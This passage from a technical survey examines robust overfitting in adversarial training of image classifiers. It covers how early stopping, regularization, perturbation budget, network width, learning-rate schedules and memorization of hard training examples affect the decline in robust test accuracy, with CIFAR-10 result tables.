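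These gains came with lower clean accuracy, which was 82.7% for TRADES and 80.5% for MART, compared with 84.9% for PGD training. Gowal and colleagues also trained with PGD at a budget of 9.6/255 while still testing at 8/255, and got 51.8% robust and 83.6% clean accuracy, which is about as good as TRADES. TRADES's remaining lead may therefore reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, which PGD training can also reach.

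So Rice and colleagues were right that most of the original gain did not come from the TRADES loss, but early stopping does not account for all of the rest. Under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' network had 44.0% robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues' PGD training with the same weight decay, 0.0002, reached 48.7% at its best checkpoint, and raising the weight decay brought this to 52.2%. The runs differed in other ways too, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that early stopping and weight decay contributed similar amounts.

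### Penalties, data augmentation and extra images

Rice and colleagues then asked whether the usual remedies for overfitting could make early stopping unnecessary. They tried five, each with PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

- An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, multiplied by a constant.
- An ℓ2 penalty does the same with the squared weights and amounts to weight decay.
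- Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image.
- Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels.
- Pseudo-labeling adds 500,000 extra images that another network has labeled.

For the first four remedies, they searched over the strength and reported the best setting. The table gives accuracies in percent, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10. "Final" is again a five-epoch average, except in the first row, where it is the accuracy of the checkpoint selected using the validation images.

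| Remedy | Robust, best | Robust, final | Drop | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.3 | 53.1 | 0.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 | 4.4 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 | 8.8 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 | 2.1 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 | 2.8 | 81.0 | 76.7 |
| Pseudo-labeled images | 59.8 | 52.9 | 6.9 | 82.8 | 77.0 |

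The drop for the ℓ2 penalty is 8.8 points. The paper's main table mistakenly repeats the final robust error, 55.2, as the drop, and so does the published version by Rice and colleagues. An appendix table gives the correct drop but lists a final robust accuracy of 48.6%, which would make the drop only 5.0 points.

Without early stopping, none of the five remedies beat 53.1% robust accuracy. Weak penalties left the decline in robust test accuracy in place, while penalties strong enough to remove it kept the network from fitting either the training or the test images well, so that robust accuracy was the same on both. Cutout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Mixup did better than its drop suggests, because its robust test accuracy kept improving noisily during training, but it still ended below the early-stopped network and had much lower clean accuracy.

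With early stopping added, the ℓ2 penalty and mixup came out ahead by 0.3 and 0.4 points. These differences are too small to mean much because each figure is the highest test-set reading from a single run. Only the extra images clearly helped, by 6.5 points. That network's robust accuracy fluctuated so much that its best reading might have been partly luck, but Gowal and colleagues found a similar gain with validation images and stronger attacks. The robust accuracy of their PGD-trained network rose from 50.8% to 58.4% when they added 500,000 pseudo-labeled images.

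These trials tested each remedy alone, on one dataset, and mostly in its basic form, so they don't rule out augmentation, and later versions of it did help.

### What early stopping leaves unsolved

Early stopping would avoid the decline equally well whether the network had begun to memorize hard images, fit wrong labels or rely on worse features, so its success is not evidence for any of these causes.

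Early stopping also discards everything the network learns after the peak in robust accuracy, some of which is useful. In the run logged in *robust overfitting*, the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy had 52.6% under PGD-10 and 81.1% clean accuracy. At the end of the run, 45 epochs later, robust accuracy had fallen to 48.1% but clean accuracy had risen to 83.3%. Early stopping keeps only one checkpoint, so gaining the extra two points of clean accuracy means losing more than four points of robust accuracy. A method that prevented the decline might preserve the peak robust accuracy while clean accuracy continued to rise.

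The choice of checkpoint also depends on how strong the validation attack is. Gowal and colleagues used MART and extra images to train a very large network, which had 71.1% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 60.6% under their stronger attacks. Validating with a weak PGD attack could lead to choosing such a network, or a checkpoint with the same fault, over a more robust one. They therefore recommend using strong attacks for validation as well as for the final test.

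### How papers report checkpoints now

Before 2020, papers on adversarial training rarely mentioned when training stopped relative to peak robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues compared the settings of 21 methods, which trained for 30 to 300 epochs. Only two, TRADES and the method of Rice and colleagues, stopped early. Rice and colleagues urged researchers to use validation sets to choose networks and to examine the networks' learning curves. Pang and colleagues made early stopping a default in their experiments.

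Validation-based selection is common in recent work. Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* follows a benchmark that fixes the network, the budget, the validation attack and the final test, so it can compare a new method with published results without rerunning the older methods. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) introduces new measures of robustness based on selected training images, but chooses checkpoints by robust validation accuracy alone, so the new measures don't influence which network they evaluate.

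Reporting only the selected checkpoint gives a fair comparison of usable networks but hides any later decline. Papers on methods meant to reduce robust overfitting therefore tend to report both the best and final checkpoints. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), for example, gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-20, C&W and AutoAttack at both checkpoints for its own method and four others.

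Robustness at the best checkpoint and at the last one can lead to different conclusions about the same method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* tests BETA-AT, a form of adversarial training that gives the attacker and the network separate objectives. Its best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, was about as robust as those of older methods, but its last checkpoint was much more robust than theirs. BETA-AT thus kept robustness from declining later in training but did not raise its peak. Someone who saw only the last checkpoints would have credited BETA-AT with a large gain that early stopping already provides.

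## How attack strength, network size and training schedule change the effect

On CIFAR-10 alone, the drop in robust test accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one ranges from less than one percentage point to more than eight, depending on the perturbation budget, the network and the learning rate. Any explanation of robust overfitting has to account for how the drop changes with each of these.

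### The perturbation budget

A budget of zero is ordinary training, which rarely shows a decline. Wei and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. At 2/255, robust test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak, but at 8/255 it fell severely. Dong and colleagues had earlier found no robust overfitting at small budgets. The two results hardly conflict, because noise alone can produce a slight drop.

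In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the drop grew with the training budget up to about 10/255 and then shrank. They raised the budget from 0 to 20/255, and the number of PGD steps with it, up to 25. Wei and colleagues later found the same trend. Their network lost 5.3 points of robust accuracy at 8/255 (from 47.8% to 42.5%), 4.6 points at 12/255 (from 38.7% to 34.1%) and 3.2 points at 16/255 (from 31.3% to 28.1%). They probably tested with AutoAttack or an attack about as strong, since Wang and colleagues measured almost the same accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255.

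Some of this shrinkage may only reflect lower best accuracy. Wei and colleagues appear to have tested each network at the perturbation budget used to train it, and a network with 31% robust accuracy has fewer points to lose than one with 48%. As a share of the best accuracy, the three drops are 11%, 12% and 10%, which show no clear trend.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every network at 8/255. They trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 until the first learning-rate cut, switched to a larger budget for the remaining epochs, and tested a running average of the weights. The table gives accuracies in percent.

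| Training budget after the cut | Clean, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.94 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 |
| 10/255 | 82.48 | 50.89 | 46.13 | 4.76 |
| 12/255 | 80.25 | 50.99 | 47.66 | 3.33 |
| 14/255 | 76.70 | 50.28 | 48.53 | 1.75 |
| 16/255 | 73.11 | 49.58 | 48.53 | 1.05 |

A stronger training attack can almost eliminate the drop while hardly changing the best robust accuracy, but it lowers clean accuracy by almost 12 points. The drop here also shrinks from 8/255 onward, whereas in the first experiment it grew until about 10/255. The budget at which the drop is largest therefore seems to depend on the setup, including the budget used for testing.

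The number of attack steps matters much less than the budget, at least in one comparison. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with an ℓ2 budget, the drop under PGD was 2.4 points with one-step training and 2.7 points with ten-step training.

The rise in robust overfitting at small attack budgets fits several proposed causes, including wrong labels and a change in the features the network uses. The fall at large budgets is harder to explain, so it is a better test of those proposals.

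### Network width and double descent

As a deep network grows, its test error often falls, then rises as the network becomes barely able to fit the whole training set, then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, differs from the one in classical statistics, where a model with too many adjustable parameters fits the noise in its training data and does worse on new data. One common explanation of double descent is that a network barely large enough to fit every example can do so only with an irregular function, whereas a much larger one can fit them all in many ways, some of them smooth.

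Training for longer, like adding parameters, lets a network fit more complicated patterns, so the two might be expected to have the same effect. Rice and colleagues tested this by training 28-layer Wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10. In the final checkpoints they found double descent, with robust accuracy getting worse as width increased and then improving again beyond a width factor of about 5. This turning point came well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images, earlier than the usual account of double descent suggests.

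Robust accuracy fell during training at every network width. At a width factor of 20, the largest the hardware could run, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 58.2% at the best checkpoint to 51.2% at the end. At the usual factor of 10, it fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. Doubling the width thus improved accuracy at both checkpoints but reduced the drop only from 8.2 to 7.0 points, and even that reduction is uncertain because each width was trained only once.

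Adding parameters raises robust test accuracy, at least among the wider networks, while training for more epochs lowers it. Anyone who attributes robust overfitting simply to excess capacity would have to explain why extra width helps.

### Other architectures

Comparisons between different network designs are less clear. Wang and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255, and chose the best checkpoint by PGD-20 accuracy on validation images. MobileNetV2 is a compact network for mobile devices, and VGG-16 is an older design without a ResNet's skip connections.

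| Network | Training method | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | PGD adversarial training | 46.01 | 45.27 | 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | PGD adversarial training | 44.19 | 39.66 | 4.53 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD adversarial training | 47.51 | 42.31 | 5.20 |
| WRN-34-10 | PGD adversarial training | 51.94 | 45.87 | 6.07 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 48.09 | 46.40 | 1.69 |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 52.76 | 45.62 | 7.14 |

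MobileNetV2 is the exception among the networks trained with PGD. Its best checkpoint was more robust than VGG-16's, but its robust accuracy fell by less than a point afterwards. The network may be too small to fit the attacked training images closely, though testing this would require its robust accuracy on the training set.

Network size matters much more with TRADES. The WRN-34-10 was well ahead of the ResNet-18 at its peak, but it then lost over four times as many points of robust accuracy and ended slightly less robust. So the finding that larger networks are more robust even at the end of training does not hold for every training method.

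Network size also interacts with the length of training. Rice and colleagues used TRADES to train a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, each on a 100-epoch schedule with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90 and on their usual 200-epoch schedule. Robust accuracy declined in every combination except the ResNet-18 on the 100-epoch schedule.

*Vision transformers.* The networks above are convolutional, so each layer combines only neighboring parts of the image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them, even in its first layers. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, used PGD-10 at 8/255 to train two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, that had already learned to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. Doubling the training from 40 to 80 epochs did not improve their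 robust accuracy under PGD-20 and may have reduced it by the end.

This is weak evidence for or against robust overfitting. The 40-epoch schedule first cut the learning rate at epoch 36 and the 80-epoch schedule at epoch 75, so the networks trained at a reduced rate for only four or five epochs, compared with 100 for Rice and colleagues' networks. When Mo and colleagues trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 from random weights instead, it reached only about 30% robust accuracy on the training images, so it was underfitting.

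Wei and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints of DeiT-Ti, a very small transformer, and found the same change in its features as in convolutional networks that overfit. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines when transformers can fit their training data and still classify new images well. In its tests of ViT-base with five-step PGD, robust test accuracy rose with the number of training images and with the strength of the signal relative to noise. Because those tests compare different networks rather than checkpoints of the same one, it remains largely unknown how much robust test accuracy transformers lose between their best and last checkpoints.

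### Learning-rate schedules

Because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually peaks just after the first learning-rate cut, the suddenness of the cut might seem to be the problem. Using a ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues compared the standard schedule, with its two sudden tenfold cuts, with four more gradual ones:

- The multiple-decay schedule lowers the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, from 0.1 to 0.01, over 500 epochs.
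- The linear schedule holds it at 0.1 for 100 epochs, lowers it steadily to 0.01 over the next 50, and keeps it there for another 50.
- The cosine schedule lowers it from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs along half a cosine wave.
- The cyclic schedule raises it from 0 to 0.2 over the first 80 epochs and lowers it back to 0 over the other 120.

The gradual schedules produced smoother curves, but their peaks were lower and robust overfitting still occurred. The cyclic schedule's best checkpoint came near the end, but Rice and colleagues judged that overfitting had kept the network from improving further. Stretching the cycle to 300 epochs made both the best and final checkpoints worse.

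Gradual schedules do not always lower the peak. Wang and colleagues modified the cosine and linear schedules so that the learning rate fell gradually from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150, and to 0.001 by epoch 200. They also averaged the weights. Under AutoAttack, the best checkpoint reached 50.59% robust accuracy with the cosine schedule and 50.67% with the linear one, compared with 49.89% with sudden cuts. The final checkpoints all had between 43.8% and 44.7%. Smoothing the cuts raised the peak by less than a percentage point and did almost nothing to prevent the later decline.

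A short training run with a cyclic learning rate can end at its peak robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues trained a network with one-step FGSM for 50 epochs, raising the learning rate to a maximum of 0.2 and then lowering it. The network finished with 46.8% accuracy under PGD, about the same as the 46.3% reached by the best checkpoint of their 200-epoch FGSM run. They had to choose the number of epochs carefully, because the network was undertrained with fewer and overfitted with more. The schedule therefore works much like early stopping at a preset point. Because the experiment used one-step training, it does not establish that the same schedule would work with PGD training.

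*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) prevented overfitting by halving the learning rate after every epoch from the 75th onward. The rate is between a tenth and a hundredth of its original value for only three epochs. Ten epochs after the halving starts, it is about a thousandth of that value, and the weights barely move. The paper describes the schedule as basically an early-stopped version of the TRADES schedule. With 500,000 extra images, overfitting was much less severe and a cosine schedule worked best.

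### Separating time from a low learning rate

The standard schedule lowers the learning rate in the later epochs, so the usual curve cannot show whether longer training or the lower rate causes robust test accuracy to decline. Wang and colleagues separated the two by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs. Robust test accuracy stayed roughly level when they held the rate at 0.1, but declined after they cut it, regardless of when they made the cut.

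Long training at a high learning rate is therefore harmless in this setup. But robust accuracy on the training images also stayed level, whereas it reached 94.67% by epoch 1,000 when the learning rate was cut. The high rate kept the network from fitting the training set closely, so the experiment does not show the effect of long training alone on a network that could fit it.

Wang and colleagues found that the drop also grew steadily with the size of the cut, as they increased the factor from 1 (no cut) to 20. The table gives their results for four factors, in percent, with averaged weights and 200 epochs of training.

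| Rate divided by | Clean, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 81.27 | 50.80 | 50.75 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 82.39 | 50.81 | 50.58 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 85.38 | 50.38 | 46.95 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 84.94 | 49.89 | 43.83 | 6.06 |

Small cuts to the learning rate nearly removed the decline in robust accuracy without lowering its peak, although final clean accuracy was up to four points lower. Wang and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that a lower learning rate gives training an advantage over the attack.

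The gradual schedules roughly show how low the learning rate must be before severe overfitting begins. When Wang and colleagues reran Rice and colleagues' cosine and linear schedules, severe overfitting set in after epoch 130. By then the cosine schedule has lowered the rate to about 0.027 and the linear one to 0.046. This agrees reasonably well with the table, where dividing the rate of 0.1 by 4, to 0.025, leads to a clear decline.

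Robust overfitting begins at different learning rates in different setups. In Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs, the starting rate of 0.01 was low enough. Their ImageNet network trained under an ℓ2 budget showed no significant change at 0.01 and deteriorated only after they lowered the rate to 0.001. The ImageNet network trained under ℓ∞ was already at 0.001 and deteriorated without a further cut. A low learning rate is thus enough, even without a sudden drop to it.

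Robust overfitting depends on how long training continues after the learning rate is cut. In the TRADES runs, the 100-epoch schedule did not show the full decline in robust accuracy because the networks had not finished fitting the training set. The timing of the cut matters much less. When Rice and colleagues moved it between epochs 60 and 100, the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 under PGD-10 stayed between 52.6% and 53.3%.

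| Change in the setup | Effect on the drop | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget, up to about 8/255 | Grows | Strong on CIFAR-10, where three groups of authors agree |
| Larger budget, beyond about 10/255 | Shrinks in points, perhaps not as a share of accuracy | Moderate, from two papers with an author in common |
| Wider network | Remains at every width | Moderate, from one run per width |
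| Transformer instead of convolutional network | Unclear | Weak, because training at a low rate was short |
| Gradual instead of sudden cuts | Little change | Strong on CIFAR-10, from two groups |
| Lower learning rate | Grows, unless the weights almost stop moving | Strong on CIFAR-10, with support from SVHN and ImageNet |
| More epochs at a high rate | None seen in up to 1,000 epochs | Moderate, from one network and dataset |
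| More epochs at a low rate | Grows | Strong, across several datasets |

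## Memorizing hard training examples as the cause

Robust overfitting begins once a low learning rate lets a network fit its training images more closely, so it matters what the network learns at that stage. One answer is that it memorizes hard examples, the training images whose loss under attack stays high for most of training. A network memorizes an image when it fits the image in a way that does not carry over to unseen ones. The argument has four premises:

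- Some images are hard for every network, not just for one.
- Networks fit these images late in training.
- They fit them by memorizing them.
- Memorizing them lowers robust accuracy on the test set.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the memorizing does any harm.

### The same images are hard for different networks

Dong and colleagues trained two networks of the same design with PGD adversarial training, using different random seeds, then ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, meaning that they put about 92% of image pairs in the same order. Two networks of different designs gave a similar result.

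Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, averaged each image's loss under attack over all training epochs and converted the average into a rank between 0 and 1. An image's rank differed by 0.03 on average between a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. Another table in their paper gives 0.09 for repeated runs of a single network, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.03 but is still small.

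An image's difficulty depends on the attack. Images' difficulty ranks changed by 0.17 on average between ordinary training and PGD adversarial training, so an image that is hard under attack may not be hard without one.

The easiest images in Liu and colleagues' ranking look alike and show typical views of their class. The hardest are varied and atypical, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled. Some classes also have more hard images than others. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often a network misclassified them during training, a measure that closely tracks average loss. Birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs were more common among the hard images, and horses and vehicles were more common among the easy ones.

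### Why an attack affects hard images more

Lee and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why hard images become so much harder under attack. Its weight vector has length 1, and d is an input's margin, its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the weights has length:

(1 − σ(d)) · ‖x‖, where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The factor 1 − σ(d) is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class. If all inputs have about the same length, this factor determines how much each example affects the weight update. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε moves the input straight toward the boundary and reduces its margin to d − ε.

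Suppose an easy example has a margin of 4 and a hard one a margin of 1. Without an attack, their gradient factors are 0.018 and 0.269. An attack with ε = 1 shrinks the margins to 3 and 0 and raises the factors to 0.047 and 0.5, so the difference between the factors grows from 0.25 to 0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that an attack increases this difference whenever ε is less than the average of the two margins, which is 2.5 here.

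The theorem concerns the difference, not the ratio. The hard example pulled 15 times as strongly as the easy one before the attack but only about 11 times as strongly afterwards, so the attack narrowed the relative gap. Real networks behaved more as the theorem suggests. Lee and colleagues trained networks at budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8/255 and measured the distance between each prediction and the one-hot label. As the budget rose, this distance grew considerably for the 10,000 hardest images but only slightly for the 10,000 easiest.

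### Networks fit hard images late

Liu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's loss while a ResNet-18 trained on all of them. The easiest group's loss fell first. Late in training, the harder groups' loss fell fastest while robust test accuracy declined.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a WRN-28-10. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images started to rise and robust test accuracy started to fall. Robust accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images did not change. The rise and the fall were both steeper at larger budgets.

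This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that 1,000 epochs at a high learning rate do no damage, since robust accuracy on the training images also stayed level in those runs. But the timing is weak evidence of a cause, because a cut in the learning rate affects the whole network, and any of its other effects would begin at the same epoch.

### Whether the fitting is memorization

A network may not be able to memorize attacked images, because it has to give the same answer throughout a small region around each image. Dong and colleagues tested this by replacing all the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, which leaves nothing general to learn. A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES at a perturbation budget of 8/255 reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The same network could not fit the random labels with PGD adversarial training, and changing the network, optimizer, budget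 or number of attack steps did not help.

Dong and colleagues attribute PGD training's failure to fit random labels to unstable gradients. A small change in the weights also changes the attack, so the gradient of the training loss can change sharply from one update to the next. TRADES starts more smoothly because its clean term dominates at first. For about 25 epochs, its accuracy on the clean training images rose while its robust accuracy did not. PGD training also fitted the random labels when Dong and colleagues gave it a similar start, with a loss that shifted gradually from clean to attacked images.

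Networks therefore have enough capacity to memorize attacked images, but this doesn't show that they do so when the labels are correct. A method's ability to fit random labels also doesn't predict how much it overfits. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 overfitted much less with TRADES than with PGD training.

Lee and colleagues tested memorization with the correct labels. They trained one network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and another on the 45,000 left after removing the 5,000 hardest, then attacked both networks on those 5,000 images. The network trained on them reached up to 100% robust accuracy, and the other scored about 0%. When they removed the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network trained without them still classified many of them correctly under attack.

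This is memorization by definition, but the choice of images made the result likely. Lee and colleagues picked images that networks misclassify for much of training, and a network that has not trained on such images will usually misclassify them.

A network also memorizes images outside the 5,000 hardest. We can measure memorization of an image as the chance that a network classifies it correctly under attack after training on it, minus the chance after training without it. Averaged over the training set, this difference is roughly the robust generalization gap, which was about 50 points in Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. By this measure, a network that fits its whole training set under attack memorizes about half of it. It is therefore hard to dispute that networks memorize, but a large gap alone does not make test accuracy fall.

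A network learns little from adversarial training on hard images alone. Lee and colleagues trained networks on sets of 10,000 easy or hard images and measured robust accuracy with adaptive auto attack (A³), a faster relative of AutoAttack. After PGD training at 8/255, the network trained on easy images had 61.63% clean and 39.56% robust accuracy. The one trained on hard images had 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, the latter below the 10% expected from guessing. With ordinary training, the two sets gave similar clean accuracy, 78.46% and 77.60%.

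When Liu and colleagues ran PGD training on the 1,000 hardest images from each class, robust test accuracy was still almost trivial, even after 600 epochs or with other optimizers. Uneven classes therefore do not explain the failure. In the same experiment, training on 10,000 random images led to robust overfitting, while training on the 10,000 easiest did not.

### Whether memorizing hard images does harm

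If memorizing hard images lowers robust accuracy, removing them should raise it. Lee and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 hard and 10,000 random images up to the learning-rate cut. Robust test accuracy then fell when training continued on all 20,000 images or only the hard ones, but rose when it continued on only the random ones. The three runs were identical up to the cut, so the difference must come from the data used afterwards. The rise may depend on the setup, though, because Liu and colleagues' network overfit when trained on random images from the start.

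Lee and colleagues also changed the full CIFAR-10 training set, with a WRN-28-10 and PGD training at 8/255. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Change to the training set | Checkpoint | Clean | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easy images removed | Best | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hard images removed | Best | 84.70 | 53.36 |
| None | Final | 86.82 | 46.07 |
| 5,000 hard images given random labels | Final | 82.31 | 45.67 |
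| 5,000 hard images removed | Final | 85.99 | 48.81 |

Removing a fifth of the training data raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points when the removed images were hard and lowered it by 2.1 points when they were easy. But removing the hard images lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, so the network does learn something from them about unaltered images.

The result with random labels may be the most telling. If the network had learned anything robust from the correct labels of the 5,000 hardest images, replacing them with random labels should have lowered robust accuracy noticeably. It fell by only 0.4 points, while clean accuracy fell by 4.5. When Lee and colleagues randomized the labels of 5,000 easy images instead, robust test accuracy declined throughout training.

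Removing the 5,000 hardest images recovered 2.7 points at the final checkpoint. The unmodified networks in the table drop 5.7 points between the best and final checkpoints, so the hardest tenth of the images might account for nearly half of the decline. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures probably come from training schedules of different lengths.

The benefit at the best checkpoint is less certain. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of images, best robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 52.56% under A³ but fell slightly under PGD, from 56.44% to 56.18%. At the final checkpoint, removal improved accuracy under both attacks, with PGD accuracy rising from 50.25% to 52.36%. This pattern would be expected if hard images reduced robustness mostly after the peak.

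The gain also disappears at small perturbation budgets, where there is little robust overfitting to prevent. Removing the hardest 10% of training examples raised accuracy under A³ by 0.7 points at 4/255 but lowered it by 0.3 points at 2/255.

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy improved until Lee and colleagues had removed about 20% of the images, then worsened. Difficulty is a matter of degree, and beyond some point the loss of useful data outweighs the benefit of removing hard images. They call the best cutoff intractable to find because it changes with the dataset and the budget, so they prefer to soften the labels of hard images in proportion to their difficulty.

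The benefit of removing hard examples may depend on which classes they come from. In a test with TRADES, removing the hardest 10% raised best accuracy under A³ from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing an equal number from each class raised it only to 54.22%. Lee and colleagues conclude that balancing the classes makes removal less effective, which makes sense if harmful images are concentrated in a few classes. But the gain might also come partly from the changed class proportions, and differences of about half a point between what appear to be single runs could be noise.

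Liu and colleagues trained networks on the easiest 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 images and then on all 50,000. Adding images helped, even hard ones, as long as training stopped early. This seems to conflict with the gain Lee and colleagues found at the best checkpoint when they removed hard images, but they removed them only at epoch 90, after the network had already learned from them. Hard images may therefore be useful early in training and harmful later.

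A less drastic approach is to give hard images less weight in the loss. Liu and colleagues set each image's weight to the probability that the network gives its correct class under attack. This raised a WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15% in a fast form of adversarial training. But when Lee and colleagues applied the same rule to standard PGD training, clean accuracy fell to 25.91% and accuracy under A³ fell to 21.93%. Weights based on each image's difficulty over the first 90 epochs raised accuracy under A³ from 51.80% to 53.20%.

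### What the theory of hard examples proves

Liu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on harder data is less robust. Their data come from K groups. In group k, an input with label y, which is +1 or −1, has the form:

x = y · r_k · η + noise

Here η is a fixed direction of length 1, and the noise is standard normal in every dimension. A larger r_k puts the two classes further apart and makes the group easier. They adversarially train a logistic regression classifier on examples from one group, l, with many more dimensions than examples, and test it on all the groups. Training converges to the direction that separates the training examples by the largest margin, which depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. With high probability, robust accuracy is then:

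Σ_k p_k · F(r_k · g(r_l) − ε)

Here p_k is the share of group k in the test data, and F(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The term g(r_l) measures how well the learned direction agrees with η, and it increases with r_l. The classes stand out more clearly from the noise in easy training data, so the classifier learns a better direction.

Suppose that for one test group, r_k · g(r_l) is 2 after training on easy examples and 1 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the classifier trained on easy examples has 98% accuracy and the one trained on hard examples has 84%, a difference of 14 points. Under an attack with ε = 1, their accuracies fall to 84% and 50%, a difference of 34 points.

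Liu and colleagues state that this difference always grows with the budget, but under their formula it rises to a maximum and then falls. In this example it is largest at ε = 1.5. At ε = 3, the accuracies are 16% and 2%, and the difference is back to 14 points.

On CIFAR-10, the drop in robust accuracy also grows with the budget up to a point and then shrinks. The linear model may reproduce this only by coincidence, and Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler reason. If the budget is too large for the network to fit the training set, the network cannot fit the hard images either, and robust overfitting does not occur. This explanation would be easy to check, because it predicts that networks trained at 12 or 16/255 have lower robust accuracy on their hard training images than networks trained at 8/255.

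The theorem compares classifiers that have finished training on different data, so it cannot explain why robust accuracy falls during a single run. A second theorem, for nonlinear models, comes closer to explaining this. It gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in the input that caused it. Once the training loss under attack is low enough, the bound rises as the loss falls further, and it is higher for harder examples and larger budgets. But a large Lipschitz constant only means that the output changes sharply somewhere, possibly far from any test image.

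Liu and colleagues estimated the constant for ResNet-18s trained at 8/255 on 10,000 images each. The estimate was about 39 times higher for the hardest images than for the easiest. When they trained on the full dataset, the estimate started close to the value for easy images and ended close to the value for hard ones. This fits the account well but doesn't test it directly, because the estimates are upper bounds on the constant and the theorem gives a lower bound.

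Lee and colleagues model the harm more directly, but they assume much of what they want to prove. In their second linear model, hard examples have a "memorization feature" instead of a robust feature. The memorization feature withstands attack on training data but not on test data. Lee and colleagues then prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy on normal ones. The proof requires the classifier to have a fixed nonzero bias. If the bias were zero, which is the natural value for two equally common and symmetric classes, hard examples would not affect accuracy on normal ones.

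### The case against low-loss examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, instead attribute robust overfitting to training images with a low loss. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0 to 10/255. Robust overfitting did not occur at small budgets, where most training images had a low loss under attack. It did occur at large budgets, where the losses were spread out, with many high and many low.

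Yu and colleagues then tried removing images from training at 8/255. Removing high-loss images at epoch 100, just before the decline usually begins, did not prevent robust overfitting, but removing low-loss images from the start of training did. They argue that as the network becomes more robust, the attack becomes too weak for some images, and further training on these makes the network worse.

This does not necessarily contradict the argument that hard images cause robust overfitting, because the two groups measure difficulty over different periods. Liu and colleagues average an image's loss over all of training, while Yu and colleagues use its current loss. An image whose loss is high for 100 epochs and low afterwards can therefore be hard by the first measure and, late in training, low-loss by the second. To test whether such images matter, Yu and colleagues separated images whose loss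 was already low before the learning-rate cut from those whose loss became low only after it. They found that the second group was mainly responsible for robust overfitting.

The same image can be "hard" and "low-loss" at different times. Its loss is high until the network starts to fit it. The damage would come when the network memorizes the image and its loss drops. Removing low-loss images is consistent with this explanation, because it stops training on any image the network has begun to fit, including a hard one.

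It is less clear why removing high-loss images at epoch 100 did not help. The network may have gone on to memorize the next-hardest images. When Lee and colleagues removed the 5,000 hardest images, about half of the decline likewise seems to have remained.

Lin and colleagues made a similar distinction in ordinary training. They use the term "over-memorization" for when a network suddenly becomes highly confident about certain training images and stays confident even after training on them stops. In a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the share of images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by about 20% after the first learning-rate cut.

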